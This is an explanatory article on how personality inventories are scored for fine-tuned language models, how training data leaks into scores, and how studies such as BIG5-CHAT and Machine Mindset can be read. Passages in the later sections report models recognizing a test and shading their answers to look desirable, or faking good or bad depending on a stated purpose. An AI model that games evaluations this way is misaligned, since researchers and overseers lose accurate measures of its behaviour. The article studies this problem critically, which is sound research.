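# Inventory leakage and teaching to the test when language models are fine-tuned for personality

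## How personality inventories are scored and how training can leak into the score

A personality inventory is a questionnaire of short statements, called items, that respondents rate by how well each one describes them. Psychologists wrote these inventories for people, but researchers now also give them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to continue text by training on enormous amounts of it. Some researchers also fine-tune a model, training it further on a small set of chosen examples, to make it more extraverted, for example, or more callous. They often then use an inventory to check whether the training worked. If the chosen examples include the inventory's own items, or near copies of them, the score can rise while very little else about the model changes.

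### Traits, items and keys

Most of this research uses the Big Five, the standard division of personality into five broad traits: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (order and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (warmth and trust) and neuroticism (worry and moodiness). Psychologists have written separate inventories for the Dark Triad, a group of three socially aversive traits: narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement), Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness).

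The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 items, which respondents rate from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). The published key of the *Big Five Inventory* lists eight items for extraversion and marks three of them R, for "reverse". Agreeing with a forward-keyed item, such as item 36, "Is outgoing, sociable", raises the extraversion score, while agreeing with a reverse-keyed item, such as item 21, "Tends to be quiet", lowers it. Both items are quoted from *Self Report Measures for Love and Compassion Research*, a collection of questionnaires.

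The scorer first replaces each rating on a reverse-keyed item with 6 minus that rating, so a 1 becomes a 5, a 2 becomes a 4, and a 3 stays a 3. The trait score is then the sum of the ratings, or their average if the scorer wants a number on the original 1-to-5 scale.

Reversal matters most for respondents who lean toward one end of the scale whatever the item, a tendency called response bias. Take someone who answers 4 to everything. This person has agreed to being outgoing and also to being quiet. On extraversion, five forward-keyed items contribute 4 each and three reversed items contribute 2 each, so the average is 26/8, or 3.25. The same arithmetic gives the other traits:

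| BFI trait | Items | Reverse-keyed | Score if every answer is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 8 | 3 | 3.25 |
| Agreeableness | 9 | 4 | 3.11 |
| Conscientiousness | 9 | 4 | 3.11 |
| Neuroticism | 8 | 3 | 3.25 |
| Openness | 10 | 2 | 3.60 |

In general, a respondent who gives the same rating *r* throughout scores 3 + (*r* − 3)(*F* − *R*)/(*F* + *R*), where *F* and *R* are the numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. With equal numbers of each, the bias cancels and the score is exactly 3. With no reversed items at all, the score is simply *r*, and a habit of agreeing looks just like a trait. The BFI sits in between, and its openness scale is the most exposed. (Given enough items of both kinds, a statistical model can estimate the trait and the bias separately.)

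A language model can take the same questionnaire. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave the BFI and a 300-item inventory to 18 models. They presented each item separately, with the rating scale spelled out, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers, such as "1" to "5". They counted the most probable answer as the model's response. A trait score can therefore rest on a few dozen comparisons between single digits, and a fairly small amount of further training can shift those probabilities.

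### Three terms from fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with the responses the researcher wants. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make each wanted response more probable after its prompt. An inventory item paired with the answer "5" can be used as an SFT example.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on prompts that each have a preferred and a rejected response. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and measures the change against a frozen copy of the starting model to discourage large departures from it. If the prompt is an inventory item, the preferred response could be "5" and the rejected one "1".

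In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), researchers freeze the model's original weights and train two thin matrices whose product is added to a large weight matrix as a correction. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a correction of rank 8, they train 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Researchers can use LoRA with SFT or DPO. Training so few numbers does not prevent memorization, since a complete answer sheet for the BFI is only 44 digits long.

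### Routes from the training data to the score

Training leaks into the score most directly when the model is trained on the exact inventory items with their answers. If the training file pairs "Is outgoing, sociable" with 5 and "Tends to be quiet" with 1, the extraversion score rises as soon as the model links those strings to those digits. The model's other behavior doesn't have to change. It could write the same emails as before and give the same rating to a statement about parties that was not in the file. Such a file is easy to assemble because psychologists often publish their materials. For example, Colby College's web page *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)* provides both the items and the scoring key for the BFI's successor.

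Paraphrased items are a less direct form of leakage. If the training file contains "I like having people around me" instead of the BFI's wording, the model has to respond to the meaning, and what it learns should carry over to other phrasings. But eight paraphrased extraversion items still cover only the eight topics in the BFI. A search of the training file for the inventory's exact sentences will also miss the paraphrases.

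A training file can instead hold other self-descriptions of the same trait, such as "I talk to strangers on trains" or "I'm usually the last to leave". The BFI score then rises only if the model generalizes from these statements about itself to different ones. This is much closer to what people mean by a trait, and scores on items outside the file would probably rise too, perhaps along with scores on other extraversion inventories. But these are all still self-descriptions, and a model could rate itself as outgoing on every published questionnaire while answering users as it did before. Serapio-García and colleagues themselves raise the concern that a model's consistent answers to an agreeableness questionnaire may not reflect how agreeably it behaves in other tasks.

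The most indirect route is through the answer format alone. If a model is trained on data in which it rates films from 1 to 5, and most of the ratings are 4 or 5, it may pick up a habit of giving high digits. Its trait scores would then move even though no example mentions personality, by amounts that depend on the keying. By the formula above, a shift from answering 3 throughout to answering 4 throughout adds 0.6 to openness on the BFI but only 0.11 to agreeableness. The habit would affect rating tasks and possibly nothing else. Format training can also help, for instance by teaching a model that used to ramble to reply with a usable number, and that too can change a score. To find out how much of a gain comes from format, a researcher needs a control trained on data that have the same layout but do not teach the target trait.

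Real training sets mix these ingredients, and distinguishing a paraphrase from an independent self-description takes judgment, because there are a limited number of ways to say that someone is talkative.

### Five leaked items out of ten

Take a 10-item scale on which a model averages 3.0 before training. Five of the items, with answers, end up in the training data. Afterward the model averages 5.0 on those five (after reversal, so it answers 1 to any reverse-keyed ones) and 3.2 on the five that stayed out. The reported score is the average over all ten:

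(5 × 5.0 + 5 × 3.2) / 10 = 4.1

The score rises by 1.1 points on a 5-point scale, which looks like a substantial change of personality, but it rises by only 0.2 on the unseen items. If those items measure the trait fairly, the other 0.9 is score inflation, the part of a gain that does not appear on other measures of the same trait.

More generally, suppose a share *p* of the items leaks, and the leaked and unseen items gain *g*<sub>L</sub> and *g*<sub>U</sub>. The reported gain is then *p·g*<sub>L</sub> + (1 − *p*)*·g*<sub>U</sub>, and the inflation is *p*(*g*<sub>L</sub> − *g*<sub>U</sub>). If only two of the ten items leaked, with the same gains per item, the score would be 3.56 and the inflation 0.36. If all ten leaked, the score would be 5.0 and there would be no unseen items to check it against.

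A model would also score 4.1 if all ten items had risen evenly to that level, which would be much better evidence of a general change. To distinguish the two cases, a study has to report leaked and unseen items separately.

The unseen items share a format, an author and often a vocabulary with the leaked ones, so some of the 0.2 gain could also be spillover from near-duplicates. Research on school testing suggests taking this possibility seriously.

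### Teaching to the test in schools

The terms for this problem come from educational measurement. In *Measuring Up*, Koretz (2008) imagines an employer who wants interns with large vocabularies and tests applicants on 40 well-chosen words. If someone teaches the applicants those 40 words just before the test, their scores rise and the employer can no longer tell who has the larger vocabulary, even though the test itself has no flaw. Koretz calls this score inflation, a rise in scores without a matching rise in the proficiency that the test is supposed to sample. A personality inventory is also a sample, with eight statements standing in for everything that extraversion covers.

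A model that learns to answer 5 to "Is outgoing, sociable" does not become more outgoing by doing so, even though the item is one of eight on the extraversion scale. The analogy understates this problem, because an applicant who learns "feckless" on the way to the interview does know one more word.

Koretz distinguishes two teaching practices that can inflate test scores. Reallocation means moving class time from untested topics to tested ones. Pupils learn the tested material, but their scores on it no longer represent how well they know the rest of the subject. Coaching means drilling incidental features of the test, such as how to eliminate wrong options in a multiple-choice question, and it can make scores exaggerate what pupils know even about the tested material. Training a model on self-descriptions that all fall within an inventory's topics resembles reallocation, and training it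 on the answer format resembles coaching. Koretz adds that both practices can produce real gains, inflation or a mixture, and that a little practice with an unfamiliar answer sheet may even make young children's scores more accurate.

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, found a considerable effect among third-graders in a large, poor urban district that had switched from one commercial test to another after 1986. In 1990 they gave the old test to some 750 pupils who had also taken the current one. In mathematics, the median pupil was at the 67th percentile nationally on the current test and the 51st on the old one. In vocabulary, the median pupil was at the 48th and the 35th. In reading, scores were roughly the same on both tests.

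They also gave other pupils a parallel form of the current test, with different questions built to the same plan. This time there was no gap, and the median in mathematics was the 78th percentile on both forms. However, this sample was stronger, and practice from the first sitting may have hidden a small drop. New questions of the same kind therefore failed to reveal a problem that was obvious on a different test. Unseen items from a language model's training inventory are like the parallel form, so they may also miss a problem that a different inventory for the same trait would reveal.

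Texas is a second case in which scores could be inflated without leaked questions. The state released its test questions after each use and wrote new ones every year, but the format and content stayed very similar. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared fourth-grade reading gains from 1994 to 1998 on the state test with gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that carries no consequences for pupils or schools. Gains on the state test ran from 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on ethnic group. On NAEP they were 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of color.

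One remedy is to build a check for score inflation into the test. Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, give the example of the Pythagorean theorem. Test writers favor right triangles with whole-number sides, so coaches tell pupils to memorize the two most common sets of side lengths, and pupils can then answer without having learned the theorem. An audit item would use a triangle whose answer is not a whole number. In trials with New York's mathematics tests, such items often behaved as predicted, but a number of the trials found nothing. It is evidently hard to choose items that are relevant to the subject but that the preparation doesn't help with, and there is no reason to expect this to be easier for personality.

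Phelps (2017), in *The "Teaching to the Test" Family of Fallacies*, disputes this account of schools and rejects the belief that high stakes lead to teaching to the test and so to artificial gains. More recent figures are also milder than the Texas ones. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) report that state test trends ran ahead of NAEP by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years from 2009 to 2024. They list teaching to the test as one of several possible explanations, along with cheating and real differences in what the tests cover. Much of this dispute is about what teachers did and why. Teaching to the test is easier to investigate in fine-tuning because the researcher can read the training file.

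A closer match to fine-tuning comes from evaluations of teaching programs, where researchers choose both the lesson and the test. Slavin and Madden (2009), in *Measures Inherent to Treatments in Program Effectiveness Reviews*, reexamined studies that the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government-backed review service, had accepted. They called a measure "treatment-inherent" if it covered content taught to the experimental group and not to the control group, and "treatment-independent" if both groups had studied the content. The effect sizes below are differences between the groups in standard deviations:

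| Subject | Studies | Treatment-inherent measures | Treatment-independent measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7 | +0.45 | −0.03 |
| Beginning reading | 10 | +0.51 | +0.06 |

The contrast held up within the studies that used both types of measure. The averages were +0.43 against −0.03 in mathematics and +0.52 against +0.06 in reading, with five studies in each subject. With so few studies and unweighted averages, the exact values deserve little weight, but the gap is large. The Clearinghouse had been averaging the two types together, the same operation that produced 4.1 in the example above.

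Slavin and Madden's rules for sorting the measures also cover response format. If a program gives pupils long practice with an unusual format and the control group gets none, any test in that format counts as treatment-inherent, whatever its content.

In one of their cases, the result depended on the comparison group. The case was a study of Daisy Quest, a program that trains young children to hear the separate sounds in words. The children who used it scored 0.85 standard deviations higher than children who used mathematics and drawing software, but 0.46 lower on the same tests than children whose teacher taught the same skills without a computer. The first comparison shows that the children learned something from the program, but only the second helps show whether the program was a good way to teach it. A fine-tuned model that outscores its own untrained version on a leaked inventory has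 passed only the first kind of comparison, which is the easier one.

### Why leakage does not show that the trait is absent

Training a language model to answer an inventory as an outgoing person would could plausibly change more than its inventory answers. The model has learned from text by a vast number of writers, some outgoing and some shy, and its output depends partly on which sort of writer the context suggests. The training might therefore push it toward writing like an outgoing person in general, including in emails and advice. It might also teach the model only which number to give for each statement. Both changes are consistent with the training data, and the score on the leaked items cannot be used to determine which occurred.

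Some evidence from prompting makes the broader change plausible. In *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*, Caron and Srivastava (2022) tested two early models, BERT and GPT-2, on a questionnaire with ten items per trait. They placed one completed item, such as "I am always the life of the party", before each of the trait's ten items and varied the adverb from "never" to "always". Trait scores tended to shift in the expected direction, and the correlation between expected and observed shifts averaged 0.40 for BERT and 0.54 for GPT-2.

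Caron and Srivastava noticed that the completed item was also among the ten questions, so a model could do well by copying. They therefore replaced the answer to that item with the model's original answer and recalculated the correlations, which fell to 0.25 and 0.40. They warn that the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, since the adjustment removes a source of variation, but the completed item clearly still had some effect on answers to the other nine.

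Serapio-García and colleagues prompted models with adjectives describing a trait at nine levels of intensity, and the induced personality carried over from questionnaire answers into social media posts that the models wrote. Self-ratings and other text can evidently change together. But a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, and a description in plain adjectives is a much richer cue than a column of digits, so neither study shows what happens when a researcher trains a model on the items themselves.

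Leakage therefore removes evidence for a trait without providing evidence against it. Suppose training on an inventory's items would almost certainly raise a model's score on them, whether or not anything else about the model changed. A higher score would then be about equally likely whether the model had acquired the trait or only learned the items, so it should barely change the odds between these two hypotheses. Telling them apart requires a measure on which they predict different results.

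## What models already know about the inventories before fine-tuning

Researchers can test a fine-tuned model on inventory items they kept out of the fine-tuning file, but this test is less reliable if the model already knew something about the inventory, as it usually does. The BFI and its scoring key are on the public web, which supplies much of the text for pretraining, the stage before fine-tuning. The model may therefore already know a held-out item, so calling the item "unseen" can only mean that it was not used in fine-tuning.

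Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tried to measure this familiarity, which they call contamination. They gave five tasks to 21 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, without fine-tuning them. The tasks covered four inventories: the 44-item BFI; the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40), which describes people's goals and asks how similar the respondent is to them; the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), which covers concerns such as fairness and loyalty; and the Short Dark Triad (SD-3).

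### The five tasks

In the reconstruction task, the prompt gives the name of an inventory and the number of an item, and the model has to write out the item. For item 36 of the BFI, the right answer is "Is outgoing, sociable". The first version of the paper scored answers by edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the answer into the item. It then divided this number by the average length of an item. The average score was 1.92, or nearly two edits for every character in an average item, partly because some models refused to reproduce the text and a refusal is much longer than the item. A revised version filters out the refusals and scores how similar the answer is to the item in meaning. For comparison, Han and colleagues also scored a plain definition of the trait as if it were a model's answer.

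In the keyword task, the model has to fill in the most informative word of an item, as chosen by a psychology expert. In "I see myself as someone who is reserved", from a ten-item short form of the BFI, the hidden word is "reserved". The score is the share of items for which the model produces the exact word.

Han and colleagues test whether models can match items to traits by showing them an item and a list of the traits that the inventory measures. For each trait, precision is the share of the items the model assigned to it that belong to it, and recall is the share of the trait's items that the model found. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and the paper reports its average over all traits. With *N* traits, guessing scores about 1/*N*, which is 0.20 on the BFI and 0.10 on the PVQ with its ten values.

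Two tasks concern the scoring key. In one, matching options to scores, the model receives an item, its trait and the response options, and gives the number of points each option contributes to the trait. For "Tends to be quiet" and extraversion, with options from strong disagreement to strong agreement, the correct answer is 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. The metric is mean absolute error, the average distance between the correct points and the model's over all items and options. Random answers have an average error of 1.60 points on a five-point scale and 1.94 on a six-point scale.

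In target score matching, the prompt gives a target score and the model must choose the option that earns it. If the target is 5 for "Tends to be quiet", the model should choose "strongly disagree". Each item is tested three times, with the lowest, middle and highest scores as targets, and the error is the average distance between the target and the score achieved. On a five-point scale, random answers miss targets of 1 and 5 by 2 points on average and a target of 3 by 1.2, for an overall error of 1.73. The overall error for random answers on a six-point scale is 2.17.

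The results are averages over the four inventories, except in the last column:

| Task | Measure | Reference level | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | GPT-5 on the BFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct an item from its number | Similarity | 0.32 (trait definition) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Supply the hidden keyword | Share correct | – | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Match item to trait | F1 | 0.10 to 0.33 (guessing) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
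| Match options to scores | Error in points | 1.60 or 1.94 (guessing) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Hit a target score | Error in points | 1.73 or 2.17 (guessing) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

### Memory or understanding

The reconstruction task gives little evidence that the average model has memorized the inventories, although the term "contamination" suggests memorization. The average model's similarity score is 0.31, no better than the 0.32 for a trait definition. A model that had never read the BFI but knew that it measures the Big Five could do about as well by describing the traits. The definition of extraversion used by Han and colleagues even contains the words "sociable" and "outgoing", which make up most of item 36.

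A few models seem to have memorized the text. Han and colleagues had another language model rate each reconstruction from 1 (highly dissimilar) to 6 (highly similar). On the BFI, most models averaged 2 or less, but GPT-5 averaged 5.74. An item's number doesn't indicate its content, so GPT-5 probably relied on memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 71% of the time, but the reconstructions it did produce averaged 4.63. GPT-5 also supplied 84% of the hidden BFI keywords, against 34% for the average model. Some of these words can be guessed from the rest of the sentence, but probably not 84% of them, because many BFI items are only a few words long.

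The F1 of 0.94 is much weaker evidence of memory, because anyone who understands the words can assign "Is outgoing, sociable" to extraversion with the list of traits in view. There is separate evidence that models understand such items. In *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus to predict how strongly people's answers to two items correlate, for 249 pairs such as "I am an extraordinary person" and "I am easily discouraged". Both models beat the vast majority of laypeople and of academic experts. The items come from a published inventory, so memory may have helped, but remembering the wording of two items isn't enough to know how people's answers to them correlate.

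Knowledge of the scoring key is the stronger finding, although random guessing is too easy a comparison. A model that assumed strong agreement always earns the most points would be right about every forward-keyed item. On each reverse-keyed item it would write 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 instead of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, an average error of 2.4. Since 16 of the BFI's 44 items are reverse-keyed, its average error across the whole inventory would be 2.4 × 16/44, or 0.87.

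Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had an error of exactly 0.87 in all three runs, so it probably ignored the reversals altogether. Most of the others did far better. Nine of the 21 models had an error of 0.00 on the BFI and the median was 0.05. The mean was 0.41 only because a handful of models did very badly, including the largest Llama model, whose 2.25 is worse than guessing. (The PVQ is a poor test of this ability because it has no reverse-keyed items.)

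It is unclear whether the successful models have memorized the key or infer it from the meaning of the items. The prompt includes the trait's name and an instruction to apply reverse-coding where the item requires it, and anyone who knows what extraversion is can see that being quiet counts against it. Inference would be the bigger problem for fine-tuning research. A researcher could get around a memorized BFI key by switching to an obscure inventory or writing a new one, but a model that infers the key can do so for any inventory whose items are reasonably clear.

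Hitting a target score seems to be harder than stating the scoring key. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no errors in matching BFI options to scores, yet they missed their targets by an average of 0.38 and 0.46 points. GPT-5 hit its targets exactly, possibly because it generates reasoning before it answers. If so, its result may overstate what a model can do when researchers read a single digit from the model's output probabilities, as Serapio-García and colleagues did. Among the models with downloadable weights, which outside researchers can fine-tune freely, the error on the BFI ranged from 0.00 for GLM-4.5 to 0.87 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, had an error of 0.03.

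### From the scoring key to an unseen questionnaire

Han and colleagues did not test whether any of this changes models' trait scores, leaving that to future work. Some earlier evidence suggests that recognizing the test can affect a model's answers. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found that GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five random items with over 90% accuracy. Telling models that they were taking a Big Five survey made their answers more socially desirable, even when the prompt contained only one question.

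Models can also produce a wanted profile from a general description of the personality. This matters more for fine-tuning than the target-matching result, because nobody would test a fine-tuned model with a prompt that states which score to produce for each item. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, drew 50 random Big Five profiles and described each with graded trait adjectives. They then asked nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to answer 60 published statements as a person with that profile would. The answers tracked the profiles. When the models had to compare statements in pairs, a format that generally recovered the profiles less well, most correlations between intended and estimated traits were still 0.50 or higher.

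Because the profiles were random, no model could have memorized the right answers, so each had to relate the statements to the traits and get the direction right. Okada and colleagues also told the models to make the best possible impression, and all nine shifted toward the desirable end of all five traits on ordinary rating scales.

Models can also respond to an even vaguer cue, the stated purpose of the test. Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, gave seven models a Dark Triad test built from everyday scenarios and varied only its stated purpose. In one condition, the test was described as part of the selection process for a job at a psychological treatment center. Most models lowered their Dark Triad scores when a good impression would help them and raised their scores when a bad one would. The shifts were less consistent for psychopathy, and an explicit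 instruction to look bad had a much larger effect than context alone.

Fine-tuning can supply a cue of this kind. Suppose a researcher trains a model on the BFI's extraversion items with an outgoing person's answers, then tests it on a different extraversion questionnaire that includes "I would rather leave a party early". Before fine-tuning, the model could already identify this as an extraversion item on which agreement lowers the score, but it had no profile to match. The training examples supply one, so the model disagrees, answering 1, and it can answer the other forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items in the same way. Its score rises on items that were not in the fine-tuning data, and perhaps not in the pretraining data either, though its other behavior need not change.

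A gain on an inventory that wasn't used in fine-tuning shows that the model has learned more than which number to give for each statement, but the gain may still come from recognizing the trait being measured and answering accordingly.

Comparing a model's scores before and after fine-tuning does not rule out an effect of prior familiarity with the inventory. The comparison would cancel out a fixed shift in the answers, since the shift would be present both times. But knowledge of the scoring key may have little effect until the model is given a target profile. Fine-tuning supplies that profile, so the effect would appear as part of the gain in scores.

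Okada et al. and Popa et al. put their cues in the prompt and did not train any models, so their results don't show how often fine-tuned models do this. A few hundred consistent training answers might well be a stronger cue than a sentence about a job application.

*FATE-5* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning models for Big Five traits, cites the likely presence of questionnaire items in pretraining data as one reason to test with several inventories and question formats. This protects well against a model that has memorized one inventory, but much less against one that recognizes what an item measures, because most published inventories ask about their traits in plain words. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025), partly by the same researchers as the contamination paper, found that models could usually name the trait or value behind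 an established item from its text alone, with average F1 scores between 0.69 and 0.83. When the researchers reworded the items to make this harder, the models' answers to items for the same trait or value became less consistent.

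## Training on conversation and self-description: Machine Mindset, BIG5-CHAT and FATE-5

Models can usually identify which trait an item measures, so training data can change their scores just by indicating what sort of respondent to be. Both conversations written in a certain style and passages in which the model describes its own personality can do this. The self-descriptions resemble the test much more closely, because answering an inventory also involves describing oneself.

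### Machine Mindset

In *Machine Mindset*, Cui, Lv and colleagues (2023) trained models to take on personality types from the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), a popular questionnaire that sorts people into 16 types using four either-or dimensions. One dimension contrasts Thinking (deciding by logic and consistency) with Feeling (deciding by personal values and regard for others).

The first stage of training used Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions with answers. For each instruction, ChatGPT chose the best-fitting MBTI dimension and wrote two answers, one for each pole. A question about how to settle a quarrel with a colleague might get a logical answer and a sympathetic one. Cui and colleagues produced an INFP model (introverted, intuitive, feeling and perceiving) by fine-tuning on the answers for those four poles.

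In the second stage, they fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about its own personality, also written by ChatGPT. They suspected that a model trained only on the first-stage data might write in character but lack a precise idea of its own traits, as children do. They also used DPO to make the model prefer, for example, Feeling answers to Thinking ones.

Machine Mindset reports MBTI results only for models that have completed the second stage. Suppose the INFP model chooses the Feeling option on an item about values and logic. It may have generalized from thousands of sympathetic answers, or it may be repeating what the second stage taught it about itself. Both explanations predict the same choice, so the result can't show how much each stage contributed.

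Giving the same questionnaire after stage one alone would help to separate the effects of the two stages. A large shift at that point would show that the style of the answers had carried over to self-ratings. If the scores moved only after stage two, the questionnaire would mostly be measuring how well the model had learned its self-description. Cui and colleagues' hypothesis suggests that stage one might not be enough, but their ablations varied the balance of the data across MBTI poles rather than the stages.

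They themselves describe the questionnaire's results as a reference point rather than definitive, citing limitations such as its multiple-choice format.

### Self-description as leakage

Self-description data can leak an inventory without sharing any sentence with it. A model that learns to say "I'm an INFP" can answer every Thinking/Feeling item to match if it has also learned what the letters mean. Learning to say "I go with my heart when I make decisions" would let it answer nearly as many. Either sentence could raise the score more than a single leaked item would.

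People's self-descriptions draw on years of watching themselves behave, but a model's may have no such basis. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) makes the related point that nobody checks a model's internal states during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When researchers train a model to repeat "I value harmony" after ChatGPT wrote it, the sentence doesn't come from observing the model being trained.

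### Training on behavior alone

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Just Style*, came close to running the comparison missing from Machine Mindset. They took its English behavior data for Thinking and Feeling, 12,159 pairs of answers, and used DPO to train two versions of each of four small models. One version learned to prefer the Feeling answers and the other the Thinking answers. They used none of the self-description data, and they gave the trained models a 46-item questionnaire without any personality prompt. The table shows how often each model chose the Feeling option:

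| Model | Before training | Trained toward Feeling | Trained toward Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.0% | 82.6% | 39.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 58.7% | 39.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39.1% | 54.3% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.8% | 56.5% | 41.3% |

All eight shifts go in the intended direction. The two versions are good controls for each other because they were trained on the same pairs with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. An effect of the format alone should appear in both. Training on answers to ordinary requests can evidently change how a model fills in a questionnaire.

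The changes are mostly modest, however. The two versions of Qwen2.5 7B differ on 7 of the 46 items, and those of Llama 3.1 8B on 9. A short instruction had a much larger effect. When Liu and colleagues told three of the untrained models to use a Feeling preference, the models chose Feeling on 87% to 96% of the items. When told to use a Thinking preference, they chose Feeling on 2% to 9%. Even the models trained toward Feeling chose it on only 2% to 13% of the items when given the Thinking instruction.

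Elsewhere, the training sometimes survived the contrary instruction better. In one task, the model had to decide whether an indirect reply to a question meant yes, no or something else. The untrained Llama 3.2 3B called 24% of the replies unclear, and the version trained toward Feeling called 72% unclear. With the Thinking instruction, the figures were 3% and 33%. The instruction had nearly erased the effect of training from the questionnaire but not from this task. (Liu and colleagues count 73.9% of 138 such comparisons as "retained", but this is generous, because they include cases in which nothing had shifted to begin with.)

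None of this shows how the original Machine Mindset models would have scored after stage one, because Liu and colleagues used DPO instead of supervised fine-tuning, trained different models and looked mainly at one of the four dimensions. They also didn't add stage two, so its contribution is unknown.

### BIG5-CHAT: no inventory items, but a named trait

In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that researchers often take personality prompts from the same questionnaires they later use as tests. They wanted training data that didn't come from questionnaires, so they used 100,000 short dialogues based on how people write.

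They began with about 846,000 Facebook posts, each labeled with its author's Big Five scores. For each trait, they fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to complete posts in the style of authors who were high or low on it. These "experts" then helped a 70-billion-parameter Llama write dialogue. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of one) a score called a logit, and higher logits mean higher probabilities. Li and colleagues added the two models' logits together:

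*z*<sub>combined</sub> = *z*<sub>base</sub> + 0.5 *z*<sub>expert</sub>

The larger model keeps the reply coherent, while the expert makes words typical of the trait more likely. The situations came from SODA, a collection of social dialogues generated by GPT-3.5. Li and colleagues took 10,000 of them, kept one speaker's line from each and generated ten replies to it, one for each level of each trait. In one example, a man asks a friend he has just helped how she feels. In the high-extraversion reply she suggests celebrating with a drink, and in the low-extraversion reply she says she is drained and wants to go back to her room.

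This procedure puts no inventory items into the dialogues, but every training prompt names a Big Five trait and tells the model whether it is high or low in that trait. Li and colleagues used the same kind of prompt when they tested the trained models on the BFI and the 120-item version of the IPIP-NEO, a public-domain Big Five inventory.

The table shows scores from 1 to 5, averaged over the five traits. Where there are two numbers, the first is for models told to be high on the trait and the second for models told to be low. The prompted models had no training and received just one sentence, such as "You are a person with high openness."

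| Model and test | No trait named | Prompted | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, BFI | 3.0 | 4.7 / 2.0 | 4.8 / 2.0 | 4.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 70B, BFI | 3.8 | 5.0 / 1.6 | 5.0 / 1.3 | 5.0 / 1.4 |
| Llama 8B, IPIP-NEO | 3.2 | 4.5 / 2.1 | 4.4 / 2.0 | 4.7 / 2.3 |
| Llama 70B, IPIP-NEO | 3.5 | 4.9 / 1.4 | 4.9 / 1.2 | 4.9 / 1.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that training outperforms prompting. On the whole it does, but only slightly, and naming the trait in the prompt is enough to produce most of the effect. Training widens the gap between high and low scores by at most 0.3 points, and not at all for the smaller model on the IPIP-NEO. The larger model had almost no room to improve at the high end.

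A test of the trained models without the trait's name is missing. The closest is a set of runs in which the prompt contained ten sample dialogues, introduced as replies from "people like you". With this prompt, the untrained 70B model scored 4.1 and 2.2 on the BFI, and the SFT model scored 4.2 and 2.1. The printed template doesn't name the trait. If the name was in fact absent, the label accounts for much of the SFT model's 5.0 and 1.3, though the ten long examples may instead have interfered with the trained behavior.

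Li and colleagues considered circularity. They tried a prompt made of adjectives such as "friendly" and "talkative". With it, the 70B model scored 5.0 and 1.0 on the BFI, which is further apart than the scores of any trained model. They rejected the prompt as a fair baseline because many of the adjectives also appear in the inventories. A trait name avoids most of that overlap, but Li and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that models learned during pretraining what the Big Five traits mean, so the name alone is a strong cue.

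The evidence that training did more than prompting comes from a separate test. Li and colleagues had their models reply to new SODA situations and used a classifier to judge which trait level each reply expressed. DPO did significantly better than prompting, while SFT did about as well. The test somewhat favors the trained models because the classifier learned from the same Facebook posts as the experts, but it measures the models' replies rather than their self-ratings.

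Their mathematics results also show that inventory scores are a poor guide to other behavior. On the BFI, the prompted 70B model scored 5.0 for conscientiousness in its conscientious version and 1.6 in its careless one. After SFT, the scores were 5.0 and 1.4. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the prompted versions solved 73.5% and 32.6%, while the SFT versions solved 86.4% and 81.7%. It's debatable whether a careless character should be bad at arithmetic, but low conscientiousness reduced accuracy far more with prompting than with SFT, even though the inventory scores were nearly the same.

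### What FATE-5 holds out

*FATE-5* reuses about 30,000 examples from BIG5-CHAT and adds 16,000 Reddit comments by users with known Big Five scores. The target for each trait is now a number from 0 to 100 instead of just high or low. A small network turns the five numbers into 64 vectors, which go in front of the model's input and act like a prompt without words. The language model's weights stay frozen at this stage. A later round of DPO, using LoRA, makes the dialogue more natural.

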